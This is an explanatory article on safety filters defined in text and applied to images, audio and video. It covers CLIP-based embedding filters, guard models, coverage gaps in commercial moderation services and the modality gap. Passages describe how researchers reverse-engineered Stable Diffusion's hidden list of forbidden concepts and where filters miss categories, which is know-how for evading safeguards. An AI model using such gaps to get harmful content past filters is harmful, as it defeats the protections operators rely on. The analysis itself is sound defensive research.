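# Safety filters written in text and applied to images, audio and video

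## How a written description becomes a filter for images

A text-specified filter is a classifier that checks images, audio or video against forbidden categories described in words. The description may be a short list of concepts, such as "nudity" or "a gun", or a policy several pages long with definitions and exceptions. Services that host uploads, generate pictures or pass images to a language model use these filters to stop sexual, violent, hateful or other forbidden material.

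The older way to build an image filter is to train it on labelled examples. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of two models that classify text under a policy the developer supplies, contrasts such models with traditional classifiers. To build a traditional classifier, people collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples, and training fits a boundary between the two groups. The classifier never receives the policy that guided the labelling and learns it only indirectly, from the examples. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier, whereas adding a category to a text-specified filter takes one sentence.

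Labelling images is slow, and people disagree about the labels. For *UnsafeBench* (2024), a test set for image safety classifiers, Qu, Shen and colleagues labelled 12,932 images by hand, using written definitions of eleven categories, and found 4,048 unsafe ones. Their agreement was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One set of labels also doesn't serve everyone, because safety policies differ between organisations, jurisdictions and cultures and keep changing, as Piao, Yan and colleagues point out in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*.

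However, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can outperform its models that apply a written policy, which also need more time and computing power. Developers still train dedicated classifiers for some of the most serious material. In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse (OpenAI, 2026).

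### From a sentence to a similarity score

The model CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) made it practical to classify images by description. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained its two neural networks together on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. One, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The other, the text encoder, turns text into a vector of the same length.

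The two encoders are trained on batches of image-text pairs. From a batch of four pairs, they produce four image vectors and four text vectors, which give sixteen possible image-text combinations. Four of these are true pairs and twelve are mismatches. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatches, which is why it is called "contrastive". Repeated over many much larger batches, this produces a shared embedding, a space of vectors in which a picture of a dog lies closer to "a photo of a dog" than to "a photo of a bus".

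Closeness here means cosine similarity. For an image vector u and a text vector v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Dividing by the denominator, the product of their lengths, leaves a value that depends only on the angle between them. This value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

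In zero-shot classification, a classifier needs no labelled pictures of its own. The builder writes a description of each class, encodes the descriptions and the image, and picks the description whose encoding is most similar to the image's. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand kinds of object, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the test's 1.28 million labelled training images. That matched ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on all of them.

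To turn similarities into probabilities, CLIP multiplies each one by a scale factor and applies a softmax, which raises e to each scaled value and divides each result by their sum. The model learns the scale during training, and the researchers capped it at 100. An example on the code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* uses that value. Out of a hundred labels for a small photograph, the model gives "snake" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 12%. These probabilities imply that the two similarities differ by only about 0.017, so the scale turns a very small difference in similarity into a large difference in probability.

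The wording of a description affects the result. "Crane" may mean a bird or a machine, and the text encoder can't distinguish them from the word alone. Radford and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points by writing "a photo of a" before each label. They also found CLIP weak on more abstract tasks such as counting objects. Safety filters may have similar trouble with categories like "harassment", which is much more abstract than "snake".

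### One image under two decision rules

Suppose a builder writes one unsafe description and one safe description, and an image has a similarity of 0.24 to the first and 0.22 to the second. Values this low are normal even when a caption fits the image, because image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the embedding space (the embedding gap).

One rule uses a fixed threshold. The filter flags any image whose similarity to the unsafe description exceeds, say, 0.25, and does not use the safe description.

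The other rule compares the two descriptions through a softmax with scale 100:

P(unsafe) = e^24 / (e^24 + e^22) = 1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88

With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter flags the image. This reverses the earlier result, even though the picture, the encoders and the unsafe description are the same.

If a slightly different crop raises the similarity to the unsafe description from 0.24 to 0.255, the image crosses the fixed threshold and the first verdict changes, even though 0.015 is less than 1% of the cosine's full range. If the crop also raises the similarity to the safe description by 0.015, the softmax still gives 0.88, because it depends only on the difference between the two similarities.

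That makes the comparison less sensitive to shifts that affect both similarity scores, but the result now depends on the choice of safe description. If the builder had chosen one with a similarity of 0.26, the probability of "unsafe" would have been 0.12. An image that fits neither description, with similarities of 0.05 and 0.03, would again get 0.88.

### Three designs

An embedding filter applies this arithmetic directly. The builder encodes the forbidden descriptions once and stores the vectors, so each new image needs only one pass through the image encoder and a few multiplications. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) established that the filter released with the image generator Stable Diffusion worked this way, with a separate threshold for each concept. The design is fast and needs little compute, but it limits how detailed a policy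 can be. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, or word pieces, and compresses them into a single vector. There is no obvious way to express a rule such as "nudity is allowed in medical teaching material" in a list of similarities.

Some classifiers that look like embedding filters only partly rely on written descriptions. Q16, which Qu and colleagues include in their tests, compares an image's CLIP vector with two text-side vectors, one for acceptable images and one for unacceptable ones. Its developers tuned those vectors on labelled images instead of encoding sentences, so changing what Q16 treats as unacceptable requires retraining.

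A guard model keeps the words as words. It is a language model with image, audio or video input that reads a written policy together with the content and returns a verdict. The AI Security Lab of Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, gives a formal version in *SingGuard* (2026):

f(x, P) → (y, z, c)

Here x is the content, which may combine a user's question, any images and an assistant's answer. P is the list of rules in force. The output y is "safe" or "unsafe", z is an optional written justification, and c names the rule that the content breaks. Because P is an input, an operator can add a rule or an exemption without retraining. But the filter may also be correct to label harmful content "safe" if no rule in P mentions the harm.

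Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the August 2026 announcement of a small guard model, shows how a language model can produce a score as well as a word. The builder writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and supplies an image or a text to judge. The program applies a two-way softmax to the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", which gives a result between 0 and 1. The builder still has to choose a threshold. *OmniGuard* (2025) extends the guard-model design to audio and video, with a written critique explaining each verdict.

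Guard models vary in how far their rules can change. In the comparison by Piao and colleagues, Llama Guard has fourteen fixed categories; an operator can exempt one, but changing the structure requires retraining. Other models accept any policy written in plain language. Reading a policy takes longer than comparing vectors, especially when the model reasons first. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one general-purpose model took 89 milliseconds per image when it answered directly and about 20 seconds when it reasoned. OpenAI limits the computation by using small, fast classifiers to select which content its internal policy-reading model examines. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches.

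The third design, the conversion filter, turns the input into text and then checks the text. A speech recogniser produces a transcript, a captioning model describes a scene, or character recognition extracts the writing in a picture. Any text classifier can then apply the written policy. Sora 2 generates video with sound, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists audio transcripts and scene descriptions, as well as video frames, among the material the company's safety models check.

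The filter can't check anything the conversion leaves out, such as tone of voice in a transcript. Captions can also omit the details a safety filter most needs. Piao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL, a widely used vision-language model, tended to describe harmful images vaguely and omit the explicit details, which they attribute to its safety training. They had to use a second, more permissive model to restore those details. A conversion filter that relied on Qwen2.5-VL's captions would therefore often be checking descriptions that lack the explicit content of the images.

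### Where the filters sit

A service can place a filter on the request, on uploaded material or on the generated output, and large services do all three. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the sequence for an image generator. A language model first checks the request against policy. If the request passes, a multimodal monitor examines the text and any uploaded images, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to provoke violations. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models the card covers, 1.09% of these prompts produced a violating image that passed every check.

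Checking a typed request means comparing text with text, but checking uploads and outputs requires applying the written definition to another modality. These checks are hard to omit, because an innocent request can produce an unsafe picture and an uploaded photograph can change the meaning of an innocent instruction.

Live video complicates the order of checks because viewers see the output while the model is still producing it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026), from the video-generator company Runway, describes a system that checks the prompt and uploads, then samples frames from the stream, with an average review time of under half a second. A final check covers the finished video before anyone can download or share it, because a frame that looks fine alone may be a problem in context.

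### Counting the errors

Four measures recur in the evidence on these filters. The counts below are invented: a filter examines 1,000 images, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 45 of 900, or 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 80 of 125, or 0.64. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.71.

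Lowering the threshold generally raises both recall and the false positive rate, so neither means much alone. OpenAI reports both for Sora 2. On self-harm, the system blocked 99.7% of unsafe test videos and wrongly blocked 5.4% of benign ones, both the highest rates of any category in the system card. On extremism and hate, it blocked 96.8% of unsafe videos and 0.9% of benign ones.

Precision and F1 also depend on how common harmful items are. Suppose that only one in a thousand images reaching the filter in the table is harmful. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but among 100,000 images the filter now flags 80 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so precision falls from 64% to under 2%. Test sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful images than ordinary traffic does, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision in live use. OpenAI's *Introducing Images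 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If nearly all are harmless, a false positive rate of 1% would block about 40 million harmless images every week.

F1 can also be misleading, because a filter can score fairly well without distinguishing harmful images from harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, a filter that flags everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50%, an F1 of about 67% and an accuracy of 50%. In one part of the test by Song and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, had almost the same scores, with an F1 of 65.9% and an accuracy of 50.0%.

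Averages across categories can similarly mislead, because they can hide that one filter is better on some categories and worse on others. On sexual images, Piao and colleagues list an F1 of 75.7% for MultiHeaded, a classifier trained on labelled images, and 35.5% for a general vision-language model prompted with OpenAI's written content policy. On violent images, the model with the written policy scores higher, at 69.1% compared with 42.6% for the trained classifier.

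### Five conditions

A missed image counts the same in a recall figure whether the policy never mentioned its content or the model failed to recognise it. The remedies are quite different. A written definition carries over to another modality only when all of the following hold:

1. The words cover the content that the builder wants to block.
2. The model connects those words to the pictures and sounds they describe.
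3. The verdict follows the policy in force, including when that policy changes.
4. Nothing else in the input, such as writing inside the picture or an unusual visual style, overrides the verdict.
5. The harm is visible in the material that the filter examines.

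## Which content the written categories cover

A filter can miss an image that its model recognises if the relevant category is not on the filter's list. Anyone can check a public list for such gaps, but the developers of Stable Diffusion's filter kept their list of forbidden concepts hidden, so outside researchers had to reconstruct it.

### Stable Diffusion's hidden concepts

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022 with an embedding filter that the developers had added three days earlier. The filter compared each finished picture with 17 vectors, CLIP's encodings of forbidden words and phrases, and blacked out any picture that came too close to one of them. The developers published the vectors, each a list of 768 numbers, but not the words and phrases they encode.

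Rando and colleagues recovered the words by encoding a large vocabulary with the same version of CLIP and looking for matches, since a word that produces the stored vector has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 to it. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts this way. Their best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95, and they got the true phrases from a list they learned of after publication. All 17 concepts, including "nude", "porn" and "explicit content", refer to nudity or sex. Their thresholds range from 0.18 to 0.22.

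The filter's written categories did not include violence, so pictures of killings passed in the researchers' trials. A better image encoder would not have helped, because the filter had no description of violence to compare the pictures with.

The filter also had three "special care" concepts, all of which described children. A match with one of these lowered the other 17 thresholds by 0.01 but did not itself block the picture. This made the filter stricter about sexual content in pictures of children. For example, the threshold for "nude" was 0.19, so a picture with a similarity of 0.185 would normally pass that check. If the picture also matched "young child", the threshold fell to 0.18 and the filter blocked it. Because all 17 concepts were sexual, the filter still allowed violent pictures of children, as it did other violent pictures.

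The filter blocked some harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked eight of them. When they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. The blocked pictures they show all exceeded the threshold for "nsfw" (not safe for work), and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+". Unlike "nude", these words don't name anything visible. People use them to label pictures online, and CLIP may have learned to associate them with things unrelated to nudity. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) left the filter out of an evaluation because of its high false positive rate.

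The filter could also miss sexual content, because a picture with many harmless details can fall below every threshold even when part of it is explicit.

The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the list to limit users' exposure to explicit words. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed change to the model's documentation, natolambert gave a different reason, that hiding the concepts would make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

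Rando and colleagues accept that limiting exposure is a valid aim but argue that the secrecy did more harm than good. Companies that built applications on Stable Diffusion could not tell that the filter ignored violence, so they had no reason to add a second filter for it. A secret list could also hide censorship. Secrecy did little to prevent reverse-engineering, since searching the vocabulary took about a minute on a graphics processor that costs less than a dollar to rent. The developers could have said in one sentence that the filter covered only sexual content, without publishing the explicit words.

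### What later versions use

For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI removed adult images from the training data. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the classifier that selected the images also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users had to work harder to generate people. The company loosened the classifier for version 2.1 and trained the model further.

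Cleaning the training data still requires a complete list of categories. A classifier that detects adult content leaves violent pictures in the data unless someone adds a check for violence.

Hugging Face's Diffusers library does not include the 2022 filter in its standard code for SDXL, a later version of the model, but an answer in the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker* explains how developers can attach it themselves. According to Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers April 2024 to April 2025, the company filters training data and fine-tunes its models to remove harmful capabilities. On its own online service, it also runs text filters on prompts and an in-house image classifier. These two checks don't apply when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer.

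### How Google turns an advertising policy into descriptions

Seventeen short phrases define even sexual content only crudely. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an embedding filter with a much more carefully written list.

A person who knows the advertising policy starts by describing pictures that would break it. For a tobacco policy, the descriptions might include "a person smoking a cigarette" and "a vape pen on a table". A language model then suggests cases the person missed and breaks complicated rules into individual visible signs. It can also caption ads that human reviewers have labelled as violations, which adds descriptions based on real cases.

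Some of these descriptions will match the wrong pictures, so the system retrieves the existing images closest to each description, and the person looks at them and labels the description "in-scope" or "out-of-scope". The out-of-scope descriptions stay in the system because they help it recognise harmless ads that resemble violations. For tobacco, "smoke rising from a barbecue" might be an out-of-scope description. A second check compares both lists with ads whose correct labels are known. It removes in-scope descriptions that often match harmless ads and out-of-scope descriptions that often match violations.

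When a new ad arrives, the system encodes its image and runs a nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored descriptions whose vectors lie closest to the image's vector. The search is approximate, which makes it fast enough for the volume of ads Google handles. The system then counts the in-scope and out-of-scope matches. Suppose an automatic decision requires a margin of three. An image with six in-scope matches and one out-of-scope match is a violation, and an image with one in-scope and five out-of-scope matches is allowed. If an image has three in-scope and two out-of-scope matches, the margin is too small.

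A language model fine-tuned for the task reviews these unclear cases, and if its confidence is low, a human expert decides. Once the system flags an image, it gives similar-looking images the same label.

Counting matches on both sides resembles the previous section's comparison between one safe and one unsafe description, but with many descriptions on each side, the result depends less on the wording of any one. The system still depends on the lists as a whole, because only images that match at least some descriptions go on to the language model. If a new kind of tobacco product resembles nothing on either list, an ad for it never reaches the language model, even if the model could have classified it correctly.

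### How many violations both detectors missed

Luo and colleagues tested the system on tobacco ads against Google's existing classifier. Human reviewers found that 90.8% of the ads flagged by the new system were real violations, compared with 89.1% for the classifier. The new system's relative recall was 63.4% and the classifier's was 48.2%. Google has used the approach to remove millions of ads that broke its policies.

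Unlike ordinary recall, relative recall counts only the violations that at least one of the compared detectors found, so it can be high even if most violations go undetected.

The published figures suggest that both detectors found roughly 12% of the violations caught by either one. Of every 100 violations caught, the new system found 63.4 and the classifier found 48.2. These add up to 111.6, so both must have found the same 11.6. This is consistent with the researchers' report that the new system added 107.3% to the number the classifier had found, since the 51.8 violations that only the new system found are about 107% of 48.2.

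A 12% overlap is small. Biologists use the overlap between two catches of animals to estimate the size of a whole population, and the same reasoning works here. The classifier found 48.2 violations, and the new system caught 11.6 of those, or 24%. If the detectors catch items independently, the classifier's finds are a fair sample for the new system, which should then have caught about 24% of all the other violations too. The estimated total is

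N = (63.4 × 48.2) / 11.6 ≈ 263

That is about 2.6 times the number found. On this estimate, the new system's recall is about 24%, not 63%, and the classifier's is about 18%. Together they would have caught 38% of the violations.

However, the two detectors are probably not independent. Both are likely to catch the easiest pictures, such as a close-up of a cigarette packet, and both may miss a product that is in neither the descriptions nor the classifier's training examples. These shared successes and misses make the detectors overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimated total too low.

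An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are 100 easy violations and 400 hard ones, and each of two detectors catches half of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Each finds 70 violations. If they are independent within each group, they share 25 easy violations and one hard one. The formula then gives a total of 70 × 70 / 26, or about 188, instead of 500, so it overestimates each detector's recall as 37% instead of 14%.

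The new system's true recall could also be above 24%. Google's method encourages people to look for blind spots. If they wrote descriptions specifically for ads the classifier had missed, the new system would tend to catch different violations from the classifier, and the overlap would be small even if few violations escaped both. The overlap would also be small if the classifier had removed some ads before the new system could examine them. In both cases, the estimated total number of violations would be too high, which would make the recall estimate too low.

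Recall can't be above 63.4%, because the total number of violations can't be smaller than the number already found. For recall to come near that limit, the detectors would have to overlap much less than chance would predict. Two independent detectors with recalls of 63.4% and 48.2% would overlap on about 31 of every 100 violations, and these two overlapped on about 12. The 24% figure is therefore only a rough estimate. Reviewing a random sample of the ads that neither detector flagged would give a better one.

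### Categories that commercial services check only in text

Most developers buy or borrow a moderation service with fixed categories instead of writing their own lists. A service may check a category in text but ignore it in images. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the example of a customer-service chatbot with separate filters for text and images. The text filter may stop a description of something harmful while the image filter lets through a picture of it.

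The table below compares documentation from four providers: OpenAI's moderation guide, AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, Microsoft's *Harm categories*, and Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* and *Moderate text*. Some of these services may use trained classifiers that don't take the written definitions as input. Either way, a customer gets no score for a category that the service doesn't check.

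| Provider | Text and images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Violence, graphic violence, self-harm, self-harm intent, self-harm instructions, sexual content | Harassment, threatening harassment, hate, threatening hate, illicit advice, violent illicit advice, sexual content involving minors |
| AWS, regions with the full release | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks | None |
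| AWS, regions with the preview | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence | Misconduct, prompt attacks |
| Microsoft | Hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm | None |
| Google Cloud (separate services for text and images) | Sexual content, violence, medical or health content | Toxic, derogatory, insulting and profane content, weapons, illegal drugs, and other topics |

OpenAI's service checks images for only six of its 13 categories. If a request contains an image without text, the service returns a score of 0 for the other seven, which include hate. An application that blocks everything with a hate score above 0.5 will therefore pass every hateful image that arrives without text, and its records will show a hate score of 0 for each one. The response includes a field listing the types of input that each score applies to, which developers can use to distinguish an image that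 was checked and scored low from one that was never checked.

OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected child sexual abuse material to this service, and offers approved organisations the separate image classifier mentioned earlier. The guide lists no such alternative for hate, harassment or illicit advice. When OpenAI announced image support in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, it listed six image categories and promised to work on more, but the current guide still lists the same six. The model does not accept audio or video, according to OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page.

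AWS's preview of image filtering covered four of its six content categories. Customers could apply the other two, misconduct (crime, fraud and similar conduct) and prompt attacks (attempts to override a model's rules), only to text. The full release, announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025), covers all six categories but is available in only four regions: Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo. Eight others, including Ireland, London and Singapore, still have the four-category preview.

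By default, only text is filtered, not images. The sample code in the AWS documentation turns on image filtering for four categories but leaves misconduct and prompt attacks on text only. A developer who copies it in Frankfurt will therefore not filter images for those two categories, although the option is available there. The filter examines only the first 100 words of any writing in an image.

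Adapting a written category to images can require adding visual content to its definition. AWS's definition of hate includes the symbols of hate groups, insults include offensive hand gestures, sexual content includes cartoons and drawings, and violence includes pictures of weapons. The definition of misconduct has no such addition and refers only to prompts and responses that seek or provide information about crime or fraud, so it is unclear whether, for example, a picture of a forged bank statement belongs in the category.

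Microsoft's service uses the same four categories for text and images, but they do not mean quite the same thing in both. The general definitions of sexual content, violence and self-harm refer to "language", and separate scales describe the severity of text and images. For self-harm, the upper levels of the text scale include encouragement and instructions, whereas the highest image level refers to explicit depictions with "high gore". Under that wording, a diagram showing a method of self-harm without gore might get a low rating even though written instructions for the same method would get a high one. The text scale is also finer, with severities from 0 to 7, while an image gets 0, 2, 4 or 6.

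Google's text and image services have different category lists. Several of the text service's 16 categories, such as finance and law, are topics that a customer may want to handle with care rather than harms in themselves. The image service has five categories: adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy. It has none for insults, drugs or self-harm. Unlike the text service, it has no separate score for weapons, though a picture of a gun may affect the violence score. The text list has no equivalent of "spoof".

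### Harms outside the usual categories

Sex and violence appear on all four providers' image lists, but biased images often don't fit the categories that filters use. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared the judgements of raters from diverse demographic groups with those of raters applying a policy and of two classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The policy raters and both classifiers missed a large share of the images that the diverse raters found harmful because of bias. The policy raters and LlavaGuard did better on explicit and violent images, while ShieldGemma did better only on explicit ones. All three judged the same 88 images unsafe, 9% of the set, and only 16 of these concerned bias.

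The policy raters are people who can see what is in a picture, so poor recognition is unlikely to explain their misses. Either the policy did not cover what the diverse raters objected to, or the two groups disagreed about what counts as harmful.

A larger gap concerns images that are harmful because of what people can do with them, which *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls functional visual harm. Examples include forged records, fake app screens, and diagrams that make a dangerous procedure easier to follow. A cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medicines also counts, even though it shows nothing shocking. The researchers wrote 669 requests for such images and sent them to 11 image generators, which refused an average of 2.45% of them.

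The test set for the safety detectors contained 500 of the resulting images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images in the same formats. Each detector in the table received only the image.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
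| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with a general policy | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with detailed conditions | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with detailed conditions | 90.8% | 0% |

On this test, ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images at almost the same rate. Llama Guard 4 improved from 14.6% to 43.0% when it was also given the request that produced the image, presumably because the request often reveals the image's purpose. Filters for uploaded images usually don't have such a request.

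The last four rows compare two ways of writing the definition while keeping the model the same. The general policy covered all ten risk areas in the test, including fraud, forged identity documents and medical misinformation, but GPT-5.4 using this policy missed 37% of the harmful images. For the detailed version, Zhu and colleagues named five ways an image can help someone cause harm, such as fabricating evidence or imitating an authority. For each, they set three conditions: the image has the relevant content, the harm is substantial, and the visual presentation supports it. They also wrote an exception for context that makes the image harmless. The filter flags an image if all three conditions hold for at least one of the five ways and no exception applies.

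With these conditions, recall rose by 28 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 31 for Qwen3-VL-8B. This is good evidence that naming a subject in a policy is often not enough, and that a filter does better when the policy explains what makes an image on that subject harmful. The wording may not account for the whole gain, because the detailed version also checks its conditions separately, averaging 1.57 model calls per image instead of one, and the extra steps could help by themselves.

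The researchers also used the same five functions to write the test requests and to define the conditions. The filter therefore had a description of every kind of harm in the test, but the writers of a real policy can't count on such complete coverage. The filter had no false positives on 200 images, though its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

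## Why images and their descriptions sit apart in a shared embedding

An embedding filter gains little from even a complete list of categories unless pictures of forbidden content lie close to the words for it. But CLIP's image vectors and text vectors remain in two separate regions after training. Liang, Zhang and colleagues first described this embedding gap, which most researchers call the modality gap, in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They also found it in models that pair text with video, medical images and protein sequences.

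### How wide the gap is

The usual measure is the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector:

d = ‖mean image vector − mean text vector‖

All the vectors have length 1, so d can range from 0 to 2. Liang and colleagues measured a d of 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 photographs and their captions from MS COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 between pairs of photographs and 0.51 between pairs of captions.

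These figures also give the average similarity between a photograph and a caption picked at random. Expanding the square of d shows that it equals the average of the two within-group similarities minus half of d²:

(0.47 + 0.51) / 2 − 0.82² / 2 ≈ 0.15

A photograph and its own caption score higher, but still low. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained CLIP further on the same collection and reported an alignment of 1.38 for matching pairs. If that is an average squared distance, as is usual for this measure, the average cosine similarity is 1 − 1.38/2, or 0.31.

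| Pair | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two captions | 0.51 |
| Two photographs | 0.47 |
| A photograph and its own caption | about 0.31 |
| A photograph and a random caption | about 0.15 |

A caption is therefore usually closer to the caption of an unrelated photograph than to its own photograph. CLIP can still classify images well, because the right description only has to be closer to the image than the wrong ones are.

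### Rival explanations

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the model's state before training. A deep network with random weights maps its inputs into a narrow cone, so even unrelated inputs get similar vectors. In one untrained image network, the average similarity between two outputs was 0.99. Each set of random weights produces a different cone, so CLIP's two encoders place images and texts in different regions from the start.

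Training then fails to bring the image and text vectors together. When the researchers shifted CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other, the contrastive loss, the error that training reduces, went up. To separate the effect of the starting point from that of training, they trained one model from the usual random start and another after rotating its text vectors onto its image vectors. The first model's gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30, and the second's grew from 0.04 to 0.75. The starting point thus affected the size of the final gap, but a large gap formed even when there was almost none at the start.

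In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) trained two image encoders on pairs of identical pictures, so there was no difference in modality and no gap at the start. A simple classifier's accuracy at identifying which encoder a vector came from rose from 50%, no better than guessing, to 100% by the end of training. This is good evidence that the loss can separate the two groups by itself. However, the distance between their averages was only 0.06, and the experiment does not explain why CLIP's gap is more than ten times as wide.

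A third explanation is that captions omit much of what images show. A photograph of a street contains hundreds of details, and its caption may mention only a red bus. The image encoder doesn't receive the caption, so it has no way to select the details the caption mentions, and perfect matches are impossible. According to *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024), training then lowers the loss mainly by pushing mismatched images and texts apart, which separates the two groups.

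They tested this with pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. The pictures stayed the same while the captions listed more or fewer of these attributes. The gap shrank as the captions became fuller, and with complete captions, training closed even a large starting gap. They then trained three CLIP models on photographs from the internet, using whole, half and quarter captions, and fuller captions again gave a smaller gap.

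Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, attribute the gap between image and text vectors to dimension collapse, where the vectors use only some of the available dimensions. They prove that minimising the loss would close the gap if both kinds of vector could spread over every dimension, even if they started in separate cones. If images and texts collapse into different subspaces, the angle between those subspaces sets a minimum for the gap. The proof assumes idealised distributions and a loss at its minimum, which real training may never reach.

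In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026), Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues dispute that collapse causes the gap. In their simulations, a gap still formed when the points initially varied equally in every direction. They analyze the training steps rather than the final minimum. When two tight clusters start far apart, training first removes the variation along the line between them. The forces along this line then cancel, and training aligns the clusters only in the other directions. This leaves a nearly constant shift between each image and its text.

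Mager and colleagues offer the most recent of these explanations, which concerns the temperature, the number by which the model divides similarities before the softmax. CLIP's final temperature of 0.01 corresponds to the scale factor of 100 in the earlier examples. At this low temperature, a wrong text that scores slightly above the right one adds a lot to the loss. If the model can't correct all such errors, it can still reduce the loss they add by bringing all the similarities closer together, which packs the texts into a tight cluster away from the images.

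In one experiment, two image encoders started with identical weights and were trained on differently altered copies of the same digits. A gap of 0.75 formed between their embeddings at a temperature of 0.01, compared with only 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09.

Several of these explanations are compatible. Incomplete captions cause errors that the model can't correct, and at a low temperature, a gap effectively reduces the loss from those errors. Random starting weights probably affect the gap's final size but are unlikely to be the main cause, since a gap can form without an initial separation, and complete captions can remove that separation when it exists. Researchers still dispute the role of dimension collapse.

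### Why a threshold set on text fails on images

To see what the gap does to a filter, suppose that each image vector x is the vector y of a perfect caption plus a constant shift g. For a forbidden description t,

x · t = y · t + g · t

The last term does not depend on the image, so the gap changes every image's similarity to this description by the same amount and does not affect how the images rank.

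Since x and y both have length 1, y · g must equal −d²/2, which is about −0.34 for CLIP's gap of d = 0.82. If the forbidden description has the same dot product with g as the captions do, every picture scores about 0.34 lower against it than the picture's perfect caption would.

Suppose a builder has no labelled pictures and sets the threshold for "a photo of a gun" by testing it on sentences. The similarities in the middle column are invented, and the last column subtracts 0.34 from each.

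| Content | As a caption | As a picture |
|---|---|---|
| A man aiming a pistol | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| A rifle on a table | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| A man holding an umbrella | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| An empty table | 0.48 | 0.14 |

A threshold of 0.65 sorts the captions perfectly but misses both pictures of guns. Lowering it to 0.31 sorts the pictures perfectly.

The opposite mistake is to apply thresholds meant for images to typed prompts. The filter in Stable Diffusion used image thresholds of 0.18 to 0.22. Similar thresholds would probably block most harmless prompts, because even unrelated captions have an average similarity of about 0.51.

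The example uses a shift that leaves every vector at length 1. With other shifts, the program has to rescale the vectors afterwards, and the similarity becomes

(y · t + g · t) / ‖y + g‖

The order of the images is certain to stay the same only if the denominator is the same for every image. This holds when the shift is at right angles to the directions in which images differ, which Chowers and colleagues found to be approximately true. Small departures from this can still reverse the order of images with close similarities. If two images have numerators of 0.30 and 0.29 and denominators of 1.05 and 1.00, their similarities become 0.286 and 0.290.

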